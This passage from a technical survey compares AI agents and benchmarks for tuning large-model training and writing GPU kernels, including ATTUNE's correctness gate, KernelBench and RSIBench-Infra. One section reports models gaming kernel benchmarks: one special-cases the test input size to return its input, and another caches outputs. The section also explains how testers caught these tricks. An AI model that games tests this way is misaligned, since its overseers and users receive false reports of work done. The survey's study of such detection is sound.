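On two models, Fan and colleagues also compared ATTUNE with random search, Bayesian optimization and OptiCo. Random search ignores the scores of earlier runs, while Bayesian optimization uses them to guess which settings are promising. One version of Bayesian optimization also used a memory estimate to filter out layouts that would not fit. OptiCo (Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses four language-model agents that run jobs and adjust a fixed list of 11 settings. All tuners had the same budget and three campaigns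 per model.

| Tuner | MiniMax-M2 gain | GPU-hours | GLM-4.5 gain | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATTUNE | 164% | 203 | 34% | 669 |
| OptiCo | 22% | 386 | 0% | 1,407 |
| Bayesian optimization | 47% | 492 | 2% | 1,675 |
| Bayesian, with memory filter | 56% | 489 | 4% | 1,695 |
| Random search | 33% | 487 | 8% | 1,688 |

Bayesian optimization and random search register that a run failed but not why, and without the filter, 39% to 67% of their launches failed. OptiCo could not move the optimizer state out of CPU memory because that setting is not on its list. But on GLM-4.5, OptiCo could have chosen a layout within 2% of ATTUNE's best and never tried it.

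On MiniMax-M2, every ATTUNE campaign beat every campaign of the other tuners. On GLM-4.5, however, one random search gained 23%, slightly more than ATTUNE's weakest campaign. With only three campaigns per tuner, ATTUNE's advantage over random search on GLM-4.5 could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

Another reason for caution is that Fan and colleagues are evaluating their own tool, which Amazon already uses in production. They also wrote the software that connected OptiCo to their cluster. The catalog includes lessons from an earlier project on a relative of GLM-4.5. Fan and colleagues report that ATTUNE made Amazon's internal recipes 1.7 times as fast on average, but they had developed it on those same models. The code is public, so other teams can check the results on public recipes.

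To see which parts of ATTUNE matter, the team removed them one at a time on two smaller models, with eight GPUs and five campaigns per version:

| Version | GLM-4.7-Flash gain | Nemotron-3-Nano gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full ATTUNE | 88% | 49% |
| Without written rules and catalog | 67% | 43% |
| Only OptiCo's 11 settings | 18% | 49% |
| Without logs and traces | 73% | 48% |

Access to all settings made a very large difference on one model, where the best change was not among OptiCo's 11 settings, and none on the other, where it was. Removing the logs and traces had an effect too small to distinguish from chance. It seems an agent can get most of the gain with little diagnosis, by trying sensible changes and keeping the ones that work. Diagnosis may matter more across several nodes, because slow network traffic between them is a problem that a single node doesn't have.

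When the team checked the catalog's 155 lessons against the original records, it found that 31 were wrong. One of those errors had kept a GLM-4.5 campaign away from the best layout.

### When a faster recipe trains a different model

Some settings speed up training but also change what the model learns. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, an expert capacity factor limits how many tokens each expert processes. This keeps a heavily used expert from delaying the other GPUs, but the expert skips the tokens above the limit.

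Another setting makes GPUs exchange gradients in BF16, a 16-bit number format, which halves the traffic. In the framework Amazon uses, it also makes each GPU add up its gradients in BF16 instead of 32 bits. BF16 keeps only about three significant digits, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and small contributions to a large sum disappear. Neither setting causes an error message, so a tuner that checks only whether the job runs would accept both.

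ATTUNE therefore has a correctness gate, which the agent cannot edit. Before a run, a script compares the new recipe with the original and blocks changes to 182 forbidden settings that affect training, such as those for the data, the optimizer or the number format. It also blocks combinations of settings that trigger known bugs. The gate allows changes to settings on neither the forbidden nor the approved list, but reports them for human review.

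The second check requires the loss at the first training step to be within 5% of the original recipe's. At that point both recipes have the same weights and the same text, so their losses should differ only by rounding. In tests, legitimate changes moved the loss by less than 2%, while errors such as shifting the labels by one token moved it by more than 150%.

The gate passed all 460 legitimate runs and caught all 29 forbidden configurations, although the second result mostly confirms that the list works for the items on it. It also caught all five coding errors in the forward pass but missed all nine others, most of which affected only the weight update. For example, if a GPU fails to combine part of its gradient with those of the other GPUs, the first loss is still exactly right because no update has happened yet.

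Comparing the loss over more steps produces false alarms. Fan and colleagues applied a standard NVIDIA check, which compares two loss curves, to 27 runs of one unchanged recipe on GLM-4.7-Flash, and 151 of the 702 ordered pairs failed. They therefore treat the check as advisory only. They also ran a longer test, of 1,000 steps, on one MiniMax-M2 recipe. The gap between its loss and the public recipe's was no larger than the gap between two runs of the same recipe. Fan and colleagues still recommend a full training run before relying on a new recipe.

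### Agents that only propose

*ASAP* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that leaves the experiments to engineers. One agent reads the performance profile of an existing run, and another proposes three new layouts, drawing on technical documents and a database of past improvements. The researchers tested the system on three jobs on Google's TPU chips for which human experts had already found a better layout. Each time, its top proposal matched the experts' choice.

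There were only three cases, and the answer to one of them was already in the database. In that case, the agent had judged the existing layout well suited to the hardware, but the experts' layout cut computing time by 28%, so the agent probably looked up the answer. The other two answers were new to the system. One raised throughput by a factor of 1.43. Throughput rose by a factor of 2.58 with the other, but engineers had also increased the batch size, and Ding and colleagues do not separate the two effects.

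*PROMPTS*, by Ding, Han and colleagues, presents a later system from an overlapping team as a complement to traditional search. The system also reads a profile and gives an engineer three proposals. According to a third-party summary, Awesome System Papers' *PROMPTS*, the experts' layout was among the three proposals for all eight production jobs tested and came first for seven. Matching experts is useful, but this kind of test can't show whether an agent would find something the experts had missed.

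| System | Runs jobs itself | What it can change | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | no | parallelism layout | engineer reviews proposals |
| PROMPTS | no | parallelism layout | layout compiles, engineer reviews |
| OptiCo | yes | 11 fixed settings | job runs |
| ATTUNE | yes | any setting the gate allows | settings and first loss match the original |

### Planner, agent or both

A planner is enough when the layout is the main thing left to decide and the cost model covers the hardware and every technique the model needs. It also works before a recipe exists, whereas ATTUNE needs one to start from. Planning also takes little compute. Aceso took 31 seconds to plan for a 13-billion-parameter model on one small group of identical GPUs, while ATTUNE's campaigns on GLM-4.5 used 669 GPU-hours on average. That is still minor for a long run, because the faster recipe saves as much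 GPU time in about a day of training.

An agent is most useful when the slowness comes from something the planner's formulas leave out, such as a communication library, a memory setting or a bug. Fan and colleagues did not test ATTUNE against a planner, so their results don't show how much of its gain a good planner would have found. The winning GLM-4.5 recipe changed only the layout and recomputation. A planner that covered recomputation and expert parallelism might have found it if its cost model had accounted for idle time between kernels.

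The two approaches can be combined. AMD's *Primus Tuning Agent* searches automatically through layouts and related settings, and according to Fan and colleagues, two language models guide the search. A cost model scores each layout without a training run, which saves GPU time, but errors in the cost model still affect the search. The agent checks only that a recipe fits in memory, even though it may change the number format, which ATTUNE's gate forbids.

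The memory filter in Amazon's comparison suggests that it is safer to rule out unworkable layouts with a cost model, then choose among the rest using real runs. On MiniMax-M2, the filter reduced failed launches under Bayesian optimization from 53% to 4%. But the average gain rose only from 47% to 56%, so most of ATTUNE's advantage must have come from choosing better experiments.

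## GPU kernel tests, the most common test of systems skill

ATTUNE makes training faster by changing settings, but engineers can also rewrite the kernels. Kernel writing is easy to test because most tasks fit on one GPU and a program can score the answer.

### What limits a kernel's speed

A kernel reads numbers from the GPU's memory, computes with them and writes the results back. A good kernel overlaps these steps, so the slower of memory traffic and arithmetic determines how long it takes. Engineers call this rule the roofline model. If a kernel performs F operations and moves M bytes, on a chip with a peak rate of P operations per second and a memory bandwidth of B bytes per second, the shortest possible time is

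T = max(F/P, M/B)

An illustrative chip performs 1,000 trillion operations per second and moves 4 TB of data per second. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes 1.1 trillion operations, or 1.1 ms. At two bytes per number, reading both matrices and writing the result moves 403 MB, which takes 0.1 ms. The multiplication is therefore compute-bound, meaning that arithmetic limits its speed.

Suppose the next operation is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its arithmetic takes less than 0.0001 ms, but reading and writing the matrix takes 0.067 ms. The operation is memory-bound, so faster arithmetic would not help. An engineer can avoid nearly all of the 0.067 ms by fusing the ReLU with the matrix multiplication, so that one kernel does both before writing the result to memory.

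### How a benchmark scores a kernel

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, set the format that many later tests follow. Their benchmark has 250 tasks written in PyTorch: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 complete models. A language model writes a replacement for each. The benchmark runs both versions on five random inputs and compares the results, then times them. The speedup is the PyTorch time divided by the new time, and the score is

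fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup above p) ÷ (all tasks)

In February 2025, even the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks in a single attempt. When the models could see error messages and timings and try again, the best results rose to 43% of tasks for single operations, 72% for chains of operations and 18% for complete neural networks.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) retested the benchmark with seven newer models. Each model made five independent attempts per task, without feedback, and the fastest correct one counted. GPT-5.5 did best. Its kernels averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under the original rules but only 0.88 times under stricter rules, even though 98.4% of the tasks had a correct solution.

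Most of the drop on the chains came from making the reference fairer. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have Tensor Cores, special units for multiplying matrices. With one added line of code, PyTorch can use them for 32-bit numbers, at slightly lower precision. The original reference lacked that line, so a generated kernel could look fast just by using the Tensor Cores. Adding the line to the reference cut GPT-5.5's average on the chains from 1.67 to 0.88.

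However, training mostly uses 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores by default. In a 16-bit version of the test, GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 on the chains and 1.12 on complete models. These gains came mainly from fusion. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, also fuses operations, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare against it.

### Harder references

A company that already runs well-tuned kernels gains little from an agent that beats plain PyTorch. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests agents on 30 operations from Alibaba's live AI services, with 440 combinations of input sizes. It compares the agents' kernels with torch.compile, with Alibaba's production kernels, and with the roofline, which is the shortest possible time for each operation. The roofline score is that time divided by the measured time, with the median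 for each operation weighted by the operation's share of GPU time in production. Five operations carry about 64% of the weight.

| Model | Speed relative to torch.compile | Speed relative to production kernel | Weighted roofline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.06 | 0.85 | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.29 | 0.99 | 5.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1.10 | 0.19 | 4.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 4.3% |
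| GLM-5.1 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.63 | 0.12 | 1.2% |

On the median operation, GPT-5.5's kernel was three times as fast as the compiler's, but slower than the production kernel and far from the hardware limit. The first two columns cover only operations that a model solved correctly, which makes the weaker models look better. Opus 4.7 nearly matched the production kernels but has a much lower roofline score than GPT-5.5, because it did badly on compute-bound operations, which count for much of that score. Its median was 21% of the roofline on memory-bound operations and 0.9% on compute-bound ones.

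The scores are low partly because the test is hard. The agents had to write in FlyDSL, a programming language that hardly appears in their training data, for a non-NVIDIA chip. Expert code also often falls short of the roofline. On one attention task, the production kernel reached only about 36% of it.

Agents did better with more support. Yang and colleagues built a system that profiles a kernel, looks up advice in a library of expert notes and changes one thing at a time. With it, Opus 4.7 beat the production kernel on all three operations they tried, by 17% to 31%. They tested only one input size per operation and timed each kernel in a single run.

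The newest results, from October 2026, are better still. *D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 tasks on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs and up to 350 turns to write, test and profile each kernel. GPT-6 Astra's kernels were on average 15% faster than the experts' and 48 times as fast as the PyTorch reference. Both figures describe the same kernels, so a speedup means little unless we know what it was measured against. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 59% and 56% of the experts' speed.

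The comparison with experts is uneven because Li and colleagues took the expert kernels from existing software, which has to handle many input sizes, while the agents could tune their kernels for the 85 workloads in the test. The tasks, hardware and programming language also differ from those in Alibaba's benchmark, so comparing the two benchmarks does not show how much agents improved between July and October.

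When Li and colleagues gave the agents a written explanation of the experts' design, without the code, Opus 4.8's kernels rose from 59% to 99% of the speed of the experts' kernels. In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026) also found that, in a contest on B200s, agents with expert direction wrote faster kernels than fully autonomous ones. For most models, then, much of the gap seems to come from difficulty finding a good design. Astra needed less help, but the explanation still made its kernels 24% faster.

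### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic uses kernel writing to judge how close its models are to automating AI research. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists a kernels task in an internal suite of six, alongside tasks on language-model training, time-series forecasting and a new compiler. Anthropic considered that model below its threshold of concern for AI research. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic concludes that the model can't compress two years of progress into one, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

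Anthropic also reports how much its models speed up a piece of training code, a figure that rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. If the arithmetic stayed the same, a speedup of 52 times means the original code used less than 2% of the hardware's peak. The trend shows that models have become much better at fixing slow code, but a well-tuned run offers far less to gain. Meta trained Llama 3 405B at about 40% of peak, so no rewrite that kept the same arithmetic and number format could have made that run more than 2.5 times as fast.

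### How agents cheat, and how testers respond

The highest speedup in Zhang and colleagues' tests came from code that returned its input unchanged. The task was to compute a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are. The test inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output was the same as the input. GPT-5.5's code checked whether the input was the exact size used in the test, 4,096 by 393,216, and if so returned it. For any other size, it ran a real ReLU kernel. The benchmark marked the output correct and recorded a 374-fold speedup.

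According to the roofline model, a kernel that computes the whole ReLU could not have achieved this 374-fold speedup over PyTorch. The input has 1.6 billion four-byte numbers, so the kernel has to move 12.9 GB to read each number and write its result. At the test GPU's bandwidth of 4.8 TB per second, that takes at least 2.7 ms. PyTorch would have had to take about a second for the speedup to be real.

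Yang and colleagues treat any kernel that beats the roofline as a measurement error. But a valid kernel can beat it, because the limit assumes the kernel does the same arithmetic as the reference. One of Li and colleagues' tasks comes from Muon, an optimizer that repeatedly multiplies large rectangular matrices. The experts' method combines several steps on smaller square matrices, which gives the same result, apart from rounding, with less work. Some agents' kernels on this task beat the limit legitimately, so Li and colleagues dropped the roofline-based score they had considered.

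Zhang and colleagues caught the ReLU trick by testing each kernel on inputs of the same size with the values multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. They rejected any kernel that failed on one of these versions. On 14% of the tasks, at least one model produced a kernel that passed the original check but failed the new one. Some of these failures were bugs rather than tricks. For example, one kernel calculated a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which loses precision for some inputs. The team then had two language models read the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six as suspicious, and a manual review confirmed four of them.

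Agents can exploit *KernelBench*-style timing in another way, because it runs the same operation repeatedly. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes an agent whose kernel saved its first output and returned it on later calls, for a reported speedup of more than 1,000 times. The team then added rules against cheating to every agent's prompt, but these work only if the agent follows them. Li and colleagues' check is harder to evade because it runs each kernel again on new inputs.

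Agents can also pass without writing the kernel. In Alibaba's test, Qwen3.7-Max solved 84.8% of the cases, but its programs spent only 43.8% of their GPU time in FlyDSL code. The rest went to existing PyTorch or vendor kernels. An engineer might reasonably do the same at work, but passing this way is weak evidence that the model can write kernels.

### Communication code

Most kernel tests leave out communication between GPUs. *CommBench* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests it with 101 tasks, which include messages between two GPUs, collectives, the routing of tokens to experts, and kernels that compute and communicate at once. The model fills in missing parts of a program, and the benchmark runs the program on real hardware, including nodes connected by a network. The score is the share of tasks solved times the average speed relative to expert code.

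| Model | Correct | Correct and at least 95% of expert speed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.4% | 30.7% | 0.467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.6% | 25.7% | 0.305 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.7% | 20.8% | 0.282 |
| GLM-5.1 | 29.7% | 17.8% | 0.281 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.7% | 18.8% | 0.275 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 26.7% | 15.8% | 0.269 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.8% | 12.9% | 0.197 |

These results come from one attempt per task. In a separate trial with five attempts per task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 42 tasks instead of 20, but still none that used MSCCL++, a specialized communication library. In one MSCCL++ task, all seven models failed before their code could run, mostly because the code called functions or included files that do not exist. An agent that could read the library's documentation might avoid many of these errors.

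Other failures involved timing. In one task, which all seven models failed, some GPU threads had to wait for data from others. GPT-5.5 wrote code in which the waiting threads could run first and block the threads supplying the data, so the program hung.

The ranking also depends on the budget. GPT-5.5 cost $1.91 per task, compared with $0.21 for Opus 4.7 and $0.26 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Ma and colleagues gave the two cheaper models repeated attempts with feedback, at about GPT-5.5's cost per task, both scored 0.69. GPT-5.5 still had only one attempt, so this compares value for money rather than skill.

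### What a kernel score predicts

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether models that write good kernels are also good at the rest of training engineering. Several models appear in more than one benchmark, so the published scores allow a rough check. The four models in both *KernelBench-Verified* and *CommBench* rank in the same order by overall score: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.7 and Kimi-K2.6. For the six models in both Alibaba's benchmark and *CommBench*, the rank correlation between their main scores is 0.77, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

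With six models, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about one time in ten. Ma and colleagues also ran Qwen3.7-Max with its reasoning turned off, which may have lowered its rank. Even if the correlation is real, the most likely explanation is that more capable models do better on most programming tasks, so it does not show that practice with kernels makes models better at communication code.

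Even within one benchmark, models that solve more tasks don't necessarily write faster kernels. Across the seven models in *KernelBench-Verified*, the rank correlation between the share of tasks solved and the average speedup is zero. Gemini 3 Flash solved 96.8% of the tasks, but its kernels were about half as fast as PyTorch. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 90.7%, with much faster kernels. The lack of correlation may be partly because the average speedup excludes tasks the model failed.

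A kernel score is therefore reasonable evidence that an agent can speed up the computation on each GPU, and weaker evidence about its skill with communication between GPUs. It is very little evidence that the agent can keep a run going, because the tests contain no failing job to diagnose. It also doesn't show that a model would learn correctly with the new kernel, because Zhang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues tested only kernels that run already trained models and did not check gradients or weight updates. A kernel with a small error in its gradients could pass all of these tests and still spoil a training run.

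## Benchmarks of whole training systems, from one GPU to 32 accelerators

A faster kernel saves time only if the surrounding software uses it well. In several benchmarks from 2026, an agent must therefore improve a whole codebase or a job that already runs. The benchmarks differ in hardware and in what counts as success, so their headline scores are easy to misread.

### Real codebases on one GPU

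Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Φ-Bench*, built 85 tasks from the code of real training and serving systems. Their sources include NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, a training framework, and vLLM, which runs finished models. Many tasks recreate a change that engineers once made. The agent starts from the code as it was before the change, and the engineers' version is the reference solution. The tasks come in three formats:

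- In 55 kernel tasks, the agent completes or speeds up one operation in a single file.
- In 20 long implementation tasks, it builds a feature that affects several files.
- In 10 end-to-end tasks, it gets only a goal, such as lower latency, and may change anything in the codebase.

Each task runs on one H20, an NVIDIA GPU, even if its code comes from a distributed framework.

When the task is to make something work, the score is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. When the task is to make something faster, the agent has to beat the reference solution. If the agent's code is s times as fast as the starting code and the reference is r times as fast, then

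score = 0 if s ≤ r, and otherwise the smaller of 1 and ln(s/r) ÷ ln(r)

If the reference doubled the speed, an agent that also doubles it scores 0, one that reaches 2.83 times the original speed scores 0.5, and one that reaches 4 times gets full marks. Full marks are harder to get when the engineers achieved a larger speedup. If their change made the code 5 times as fast, the agent has to make it 25 times as fast.

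| Score (%) | Kernels | Long implementation | End-to-end | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.2 | 21.6 | 62.9 | 36.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 26.1 | 19.6 | 56.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 28.8 | 16.6 | 44.1 | 27.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.5 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 24.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.1 | 11.5 | 2.0 | 13.3 |

All eight models tested, including the three not shown here, scored lower on long implementation than on kernels. But most models did best on the end-to-end tasks, which have the widest scope, so the results don't show that agents do worse as the scope of a task grows. The rules may explain part of this. Agents could make up to 16 submissions for an end-to-end task and keep the best, but only one for a kernel task. The end-to-end results also rest on only ten tasks.

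Opus 5 did better on training tasks (56.4%) than on serving tasks (26.2%). Ding, Wang and colleagues studied how Opus 5 and two weaker models approached one training task, which was to lower a small model's loss within a fixed compute budget, mainly by changing how it routes tokens to experts. One of Opus 5's edits seemed to slow training down. The agent noticed that the edit had forced the program to recompile, so the measured time included compilation. It repeated the comparison without that difference, found the speed nearly unchanged, and kept the edit, which lowered the loss. The two weaker models more often attributed good or bad results to their latest edit.

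Engineers need the same habit when a run on a cluster slows down, because the latest change is not always the cause. However, the study covers only one task, and the agent could easily repeat its experiment, which an engineer with a slow run on thousands of GPUs usually can't do.

*AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also includes system optimization, but most of its 15 tasks in this category are general programming problems such as sorting, hashing and compression. Every task in the benchmark runs on a CPU or a single GPU. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 on the system tasks and 0.68 overall. *Beyond Final Scores* reports an overall score of 0.739 for Opus 4.7 on the same tasks, but with a different scaffold, so the difference may not be due entirely to the newer model.

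Xu and colleagues found that persistence predicted the final score better than the quality of the first attempt did. Some otherwise strong models stopped after a few tries, and others used up their time without a valid solution.

### A working job on up to 32 accelerators

*RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on much larger hardware. Each of its 20 tasks starts with a job that runs from an official recipe, and the agent has eight hours to make it faster. The jobs use between one and 32 accelerators, either H20 GPUs or Huawei's Ascend chips. Sixteen tasks involve serving finished models, including both tasks that use 32 accelerators. The other four are training tasks, three on eight GPUs and one on 16.

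All four training tasks adapt an existing model rather than train one from scratch. One continues training on worked examples, two use reinforcement learning, and the one on 16 GPUs trains a small model to learn from a larger one. The timed runs are short and do not include checkpointing.

An agent may change any part of the software, including libraries and compiled code, so Wu and colleagues have it submit its work as a single layer of a container image (a packaged copy of a machine's software). The layer records every file the agent added, changed or deleted, whereas a list of edits to one codebase would miss changes made elsewhere. The testers add the layer to a clean copy of the original software on every rank and start the job. A separate program, which never loads the agent's layer, then measures the speed and checks the results.

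To check training, the testers replay a fixed set of inputs through the modified software and compare its loss and gradient size with the original's after each batch. In three of the four tasks, the loss must stay within 2% of the original and the gradient size within 15% at every weight update. The fourth, which trains a model on images and text, has seven separate checks.

This is a stronger test than ATTUNE's comparison of the first loss. Each loss in a replay depends on the updates before it, so an error in the weight update may show up in later losses. Wu and colleagues tried their checks on deliberately broken runs, including one with no weight updates and one with the wrong learning rate. But the longest replay has only 64 updates, so a fault that causes damage over thousands of steps could still pass.

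### Results by model

A result counts as a success if the job passes its checks and runs more than 1.10 times as fast as the official recipe. Of 130 results, 86 (66.2%) succeeded.

| Model | Successes | Median speedup | Average time used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16 of 20 | 1.33 | 3 h 36 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 of 10 | 1.34 | 3 h 25 min |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 of 20 | 1.28 | 5 h 26 min |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 14 of 20 | 1.21 | 6 h 53 min |
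| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 20 | 1.28 | 6 h 29 min |
| Kimi K3 | 12 of 20 | 1.13 | 5 h 9 min |
| Seed Evolving | 10 of 20 | 1.09 | 5 h 42 min |

Claude Opus 5.5 has only ten scores because Anthropic's API stopped the other ten runs with a safety-policy error. Wu and colleagues exclude those tasks from its averages instead of counting them as failures. The excluded tasks include all five multi-node tasks, so the benchmark provides no evidence about how Opus 5.5 performs on them. Its success rate is also not comparable with Astra's, since the two models were scored on different sets of tasks.

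A median speedup of 1.33 means the same work takes 25% less time. Some gains were much larger. Opus 5.5 made one text model 6.1 times as fast by reorganizing its computation and reusing intermediate results.

Another success came from changing the parallelism layout. The recipe for serving Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, used tensor parallelism across all 32 GPUs. Astra and Seed Evolving both followed the usual placement rule instead, with a tensor-parallel degree of 8 inside each node and four pipeline stages. Across the benchmark, 15 of the 17 submissions that changed the layout succeeded, compared with 4 of the 9 that changed how GPUs communicate or overlapped communication with other work.

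Some successes may not reflect an improvement by the agent. Wu and colleagues examined every submission and found no new optimization in 26 of them, yet seven of those still ran more than 1.10 times as fast as the recorded baseline. Not counting these seven lowers the success rate to 61%.

### Training tasks and failed submissions

Wu and colleagues also used a simulator to estimate how fast each job could run if it used its hardware perfectly. The official training recipes already reached 36% to 68% of that limit, while the median for the serving tasks was about 20%. By these estimates, agents could make the training jobs at most 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast, depending on the task, but could make a typical serving job about five times as fast. This suggests that the 66.2% is due in large part to serving software that was far from optimal.

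The agents' submissions that changed training also succeeded less often. Fourteen submissions changed how training uses memory, for example by recomputing fewer activations, and seven succeeded. Seven submissions changed the microbatch size, and only one succeeded. A submission can contain several changes, so these counts don't isolate the effect of any one change.

Of the 44 unsuccessful results, 35 passed their checks but were at most 1.10 times as fast as the recipe. The other nine scored zero: four did not deploy, four failed the quality check, and one broke the task's rules by changing a setting that affects a speech model's output.

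Quality checks failed on 3 of 26 training results and 1 of 104 serving results. In one of the training failures, Qwen3.8-Max made training 1.25 times as fast, but the replay did not match. A test of speed alone would have counted that run as a success. The higher failure rate in training may be due to stricter checks, since they compare numbers at every update, while many serving checks only require a minimum score on an exam.

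Four of the 30 multi-node results failed to deploy, all on two-node jobs, compared with none of the 100 single-node results. Three of the four involved the same model on Huawei chips, so the cause may be specific to that task. The agent submits its work before deployment, so the benchmark records these failures but does not test whether the agent could find their cause.

### Why 36.5% and 66.2% do not conflict

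The best agent's 36.5% score on one GPU is not directly comparable with the 66.2% success rate on hardware that is often much larger, because the two figures measure different things. The 36.5% is one model's average score under a rule that gives no credit for matching expert engineers. The 66.2% is the share of results, across seven models, that beat an official recipe by more than 10%.

AutoLab's rule for performance tasks lies between these two. It gives 0.5 for matching the reference solution and, like Φ-Bench, full marks for reaching the square of the reference speedup. The table applies all three rules to a task whose reference solution doubles the speed, assuming the agent's code is correct.

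| Agent's speedup | RSIBench-Infra | AutoLab | Φ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | no success | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1.2 | success | 0.13 | 0 |
| 2 | success | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2.83 | success | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | success | 1 | 1 |

Astra's median speedup of 1.33 would receive no credit under Φ-Bench's rule on this task. The two benchmarks also use different tasks and starting points, and they tested different versions of several models. Neither percentage measures how much of a training engineer's work an agent can do.

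### Distributed programs on four nodes

*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 benchmarks of code optimization, including its own, and found only three that measure programs running across nodes. Those three include HPCAgent-Bench itself and CommBench, the test of communication code.

The multi-node part of *HPCAgent-Bench* has 20 deep-learning models. For each, the agent writes a version for AMD chips that exchanges data through RCCL, AMD's library of collectives. The testers run it on 1 to 16 GPUs, spread over up to four nodes. With P GPUs, the score for a problem of fixed size is

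efficiency = B ÷ (P × T)

where B is the time PyTorch needs on one GPU and T is the time the agent's program needs on P GPUs. A value of 1 means that 16 GPUs finish the work 16 times as fast as PyTorch on one.

B is PyTorch's time on one GPU, not the agent's own, so an inefficient program doesn't get a high score just because it scales well. Suppose PyTorch needs 1 second on one GPU, while an agent's program needs 8 seconds on one GPU and 0.5 seconds on 16. The program scales perfectly, because 16 GPUs make it 16 times as fast, but its efficiency relative to PyTorch is only 0.125. Inefficient code often appears to scale well because slow computation leaves more time to hide communication.

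Budanaz and colleagues tested three models with open weights. With written hints about RCCL, Qwen3.8-27B produced 11 distributed programs that the testers could compare with PyTorch's distributed version on 16 GPUs. Eight were faster, and the geometric mean speed was 1.56 times PyTorch's. Kimi-K2.7 and OSS-120B reached only 0.2 to 0.5 times PyTorch's speed. A small model can evidently write useful distributed code, but the programs compute one model at a time, and none has to keep working through a long run.

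The same team measured how much results vary by chance by running two models 20 times each on four kernels. On one kernel, Qwen3.8-27B's programs ranged from half the baseline's speed to 100 times its speed, because the agent chose different algorithms. On another kernel, whose baseline already ran in parallel, the results hardly varied. Wu and colleagues ran each model only once per task, so small differences in their ranking, such as a median of 1.33 against 1.28, may be due to chance.

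### Changing the framework instead of the agent

The difficulty of a task also depends on the software the agent works with. *PithTrain* (2026) tests this with ATE-Bench, which keeps the agent and the tasks the same and changes the training framework. The frameworks are Megatron-LM (about 149,000 lines of code), TorchTitan (38,000) and PithTrain (11,000), a new framework that the paper's own team designed for coding agents.

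Of the benchmark's 20 tasks, twelve are questions about the code, four involve running and profiling the framework, and four require adding a new model design from a published paper. The tasks that run code use one node with eight H100s. Claude Opus 4.7 completed all 20 tasks in every attempt on all three frameworks, so the frameworks are compared by how much effort it needed.

The agent took a median of 88 turns to get a first training run working with Megatron-LM, 54 with TorchTitan and 26 with PithTrain. For the four new designs, it used 34 to 59 minutes of GPU time with Megatron-LM, 40 to 94 with TorchTitan and 28 to 42 with PithTrain. For one design, however, the agent wrote more text with PithTrain than with TorchTitan.

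The team attributes the difference partly to how easily an agent can trace an error. While adding one design to Megatron-LM, the agent twice defined a command-line option that the framework had already created automatically elsewhere, and each fix required changes in several files. With TorchTitan, the agent's first version of the same design ran out of memory and needed repeated debugging. With PithTrain, two of three attempts had no failures, and in the third the error message pointed to the file that needed the fix.

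Written instructions also helped. PithTrain includes a step-by-step procedure for checking that a code change has not altered training. With it, the agent needed 34 turns instead of 114 for such a check. GPU time stayed about the same because the check requires training runs.

The comparison favors PithTrain in some ways, since its developers also chose the tasks. They acknowledge that ATE-Bench leaves out changes that apply to many models at once, where a larger framework's structure may save work. Still, the results show that an agent's performance in one framework may not carry over to another. A company's internal framework may also be harder to follow than any of these three.

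### Speed or diagnosis

| Benchmark | Hardware | Training or serving | Speed or diagnosis | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ-Bench | one H20 | both | speed and working features | 36.5% (Claude Opus 5) |
| AutoLab, system tasks | CPU or one GPU | mostly neither | speed | 0.67 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| RSIBench-Infra | 1 to 32 H20s or Ascend chips | 4 training tasks, 16 serving tasks | speed | 16 of 20 tasks (GPT-6 Astra) |
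| HPCAgent-Bench, multi-node part | 1 to 16 AMD GPUs, up to four nodes | distributed model code | speed | 1.56 times PyTorch's speed (Qwen3.8-27B) |
| ATE-Bench | eight H100s in one node | training | effort | every task completed (Claude Opus 4.7) |

Agents do some diagnosis in all of these benchmarks, because they have to find bottlenecks and fix their own mistakes. But they usually know what they just changed, and they can rerun the program. None of the benchmarks gives an agent a failing run that someone else started.

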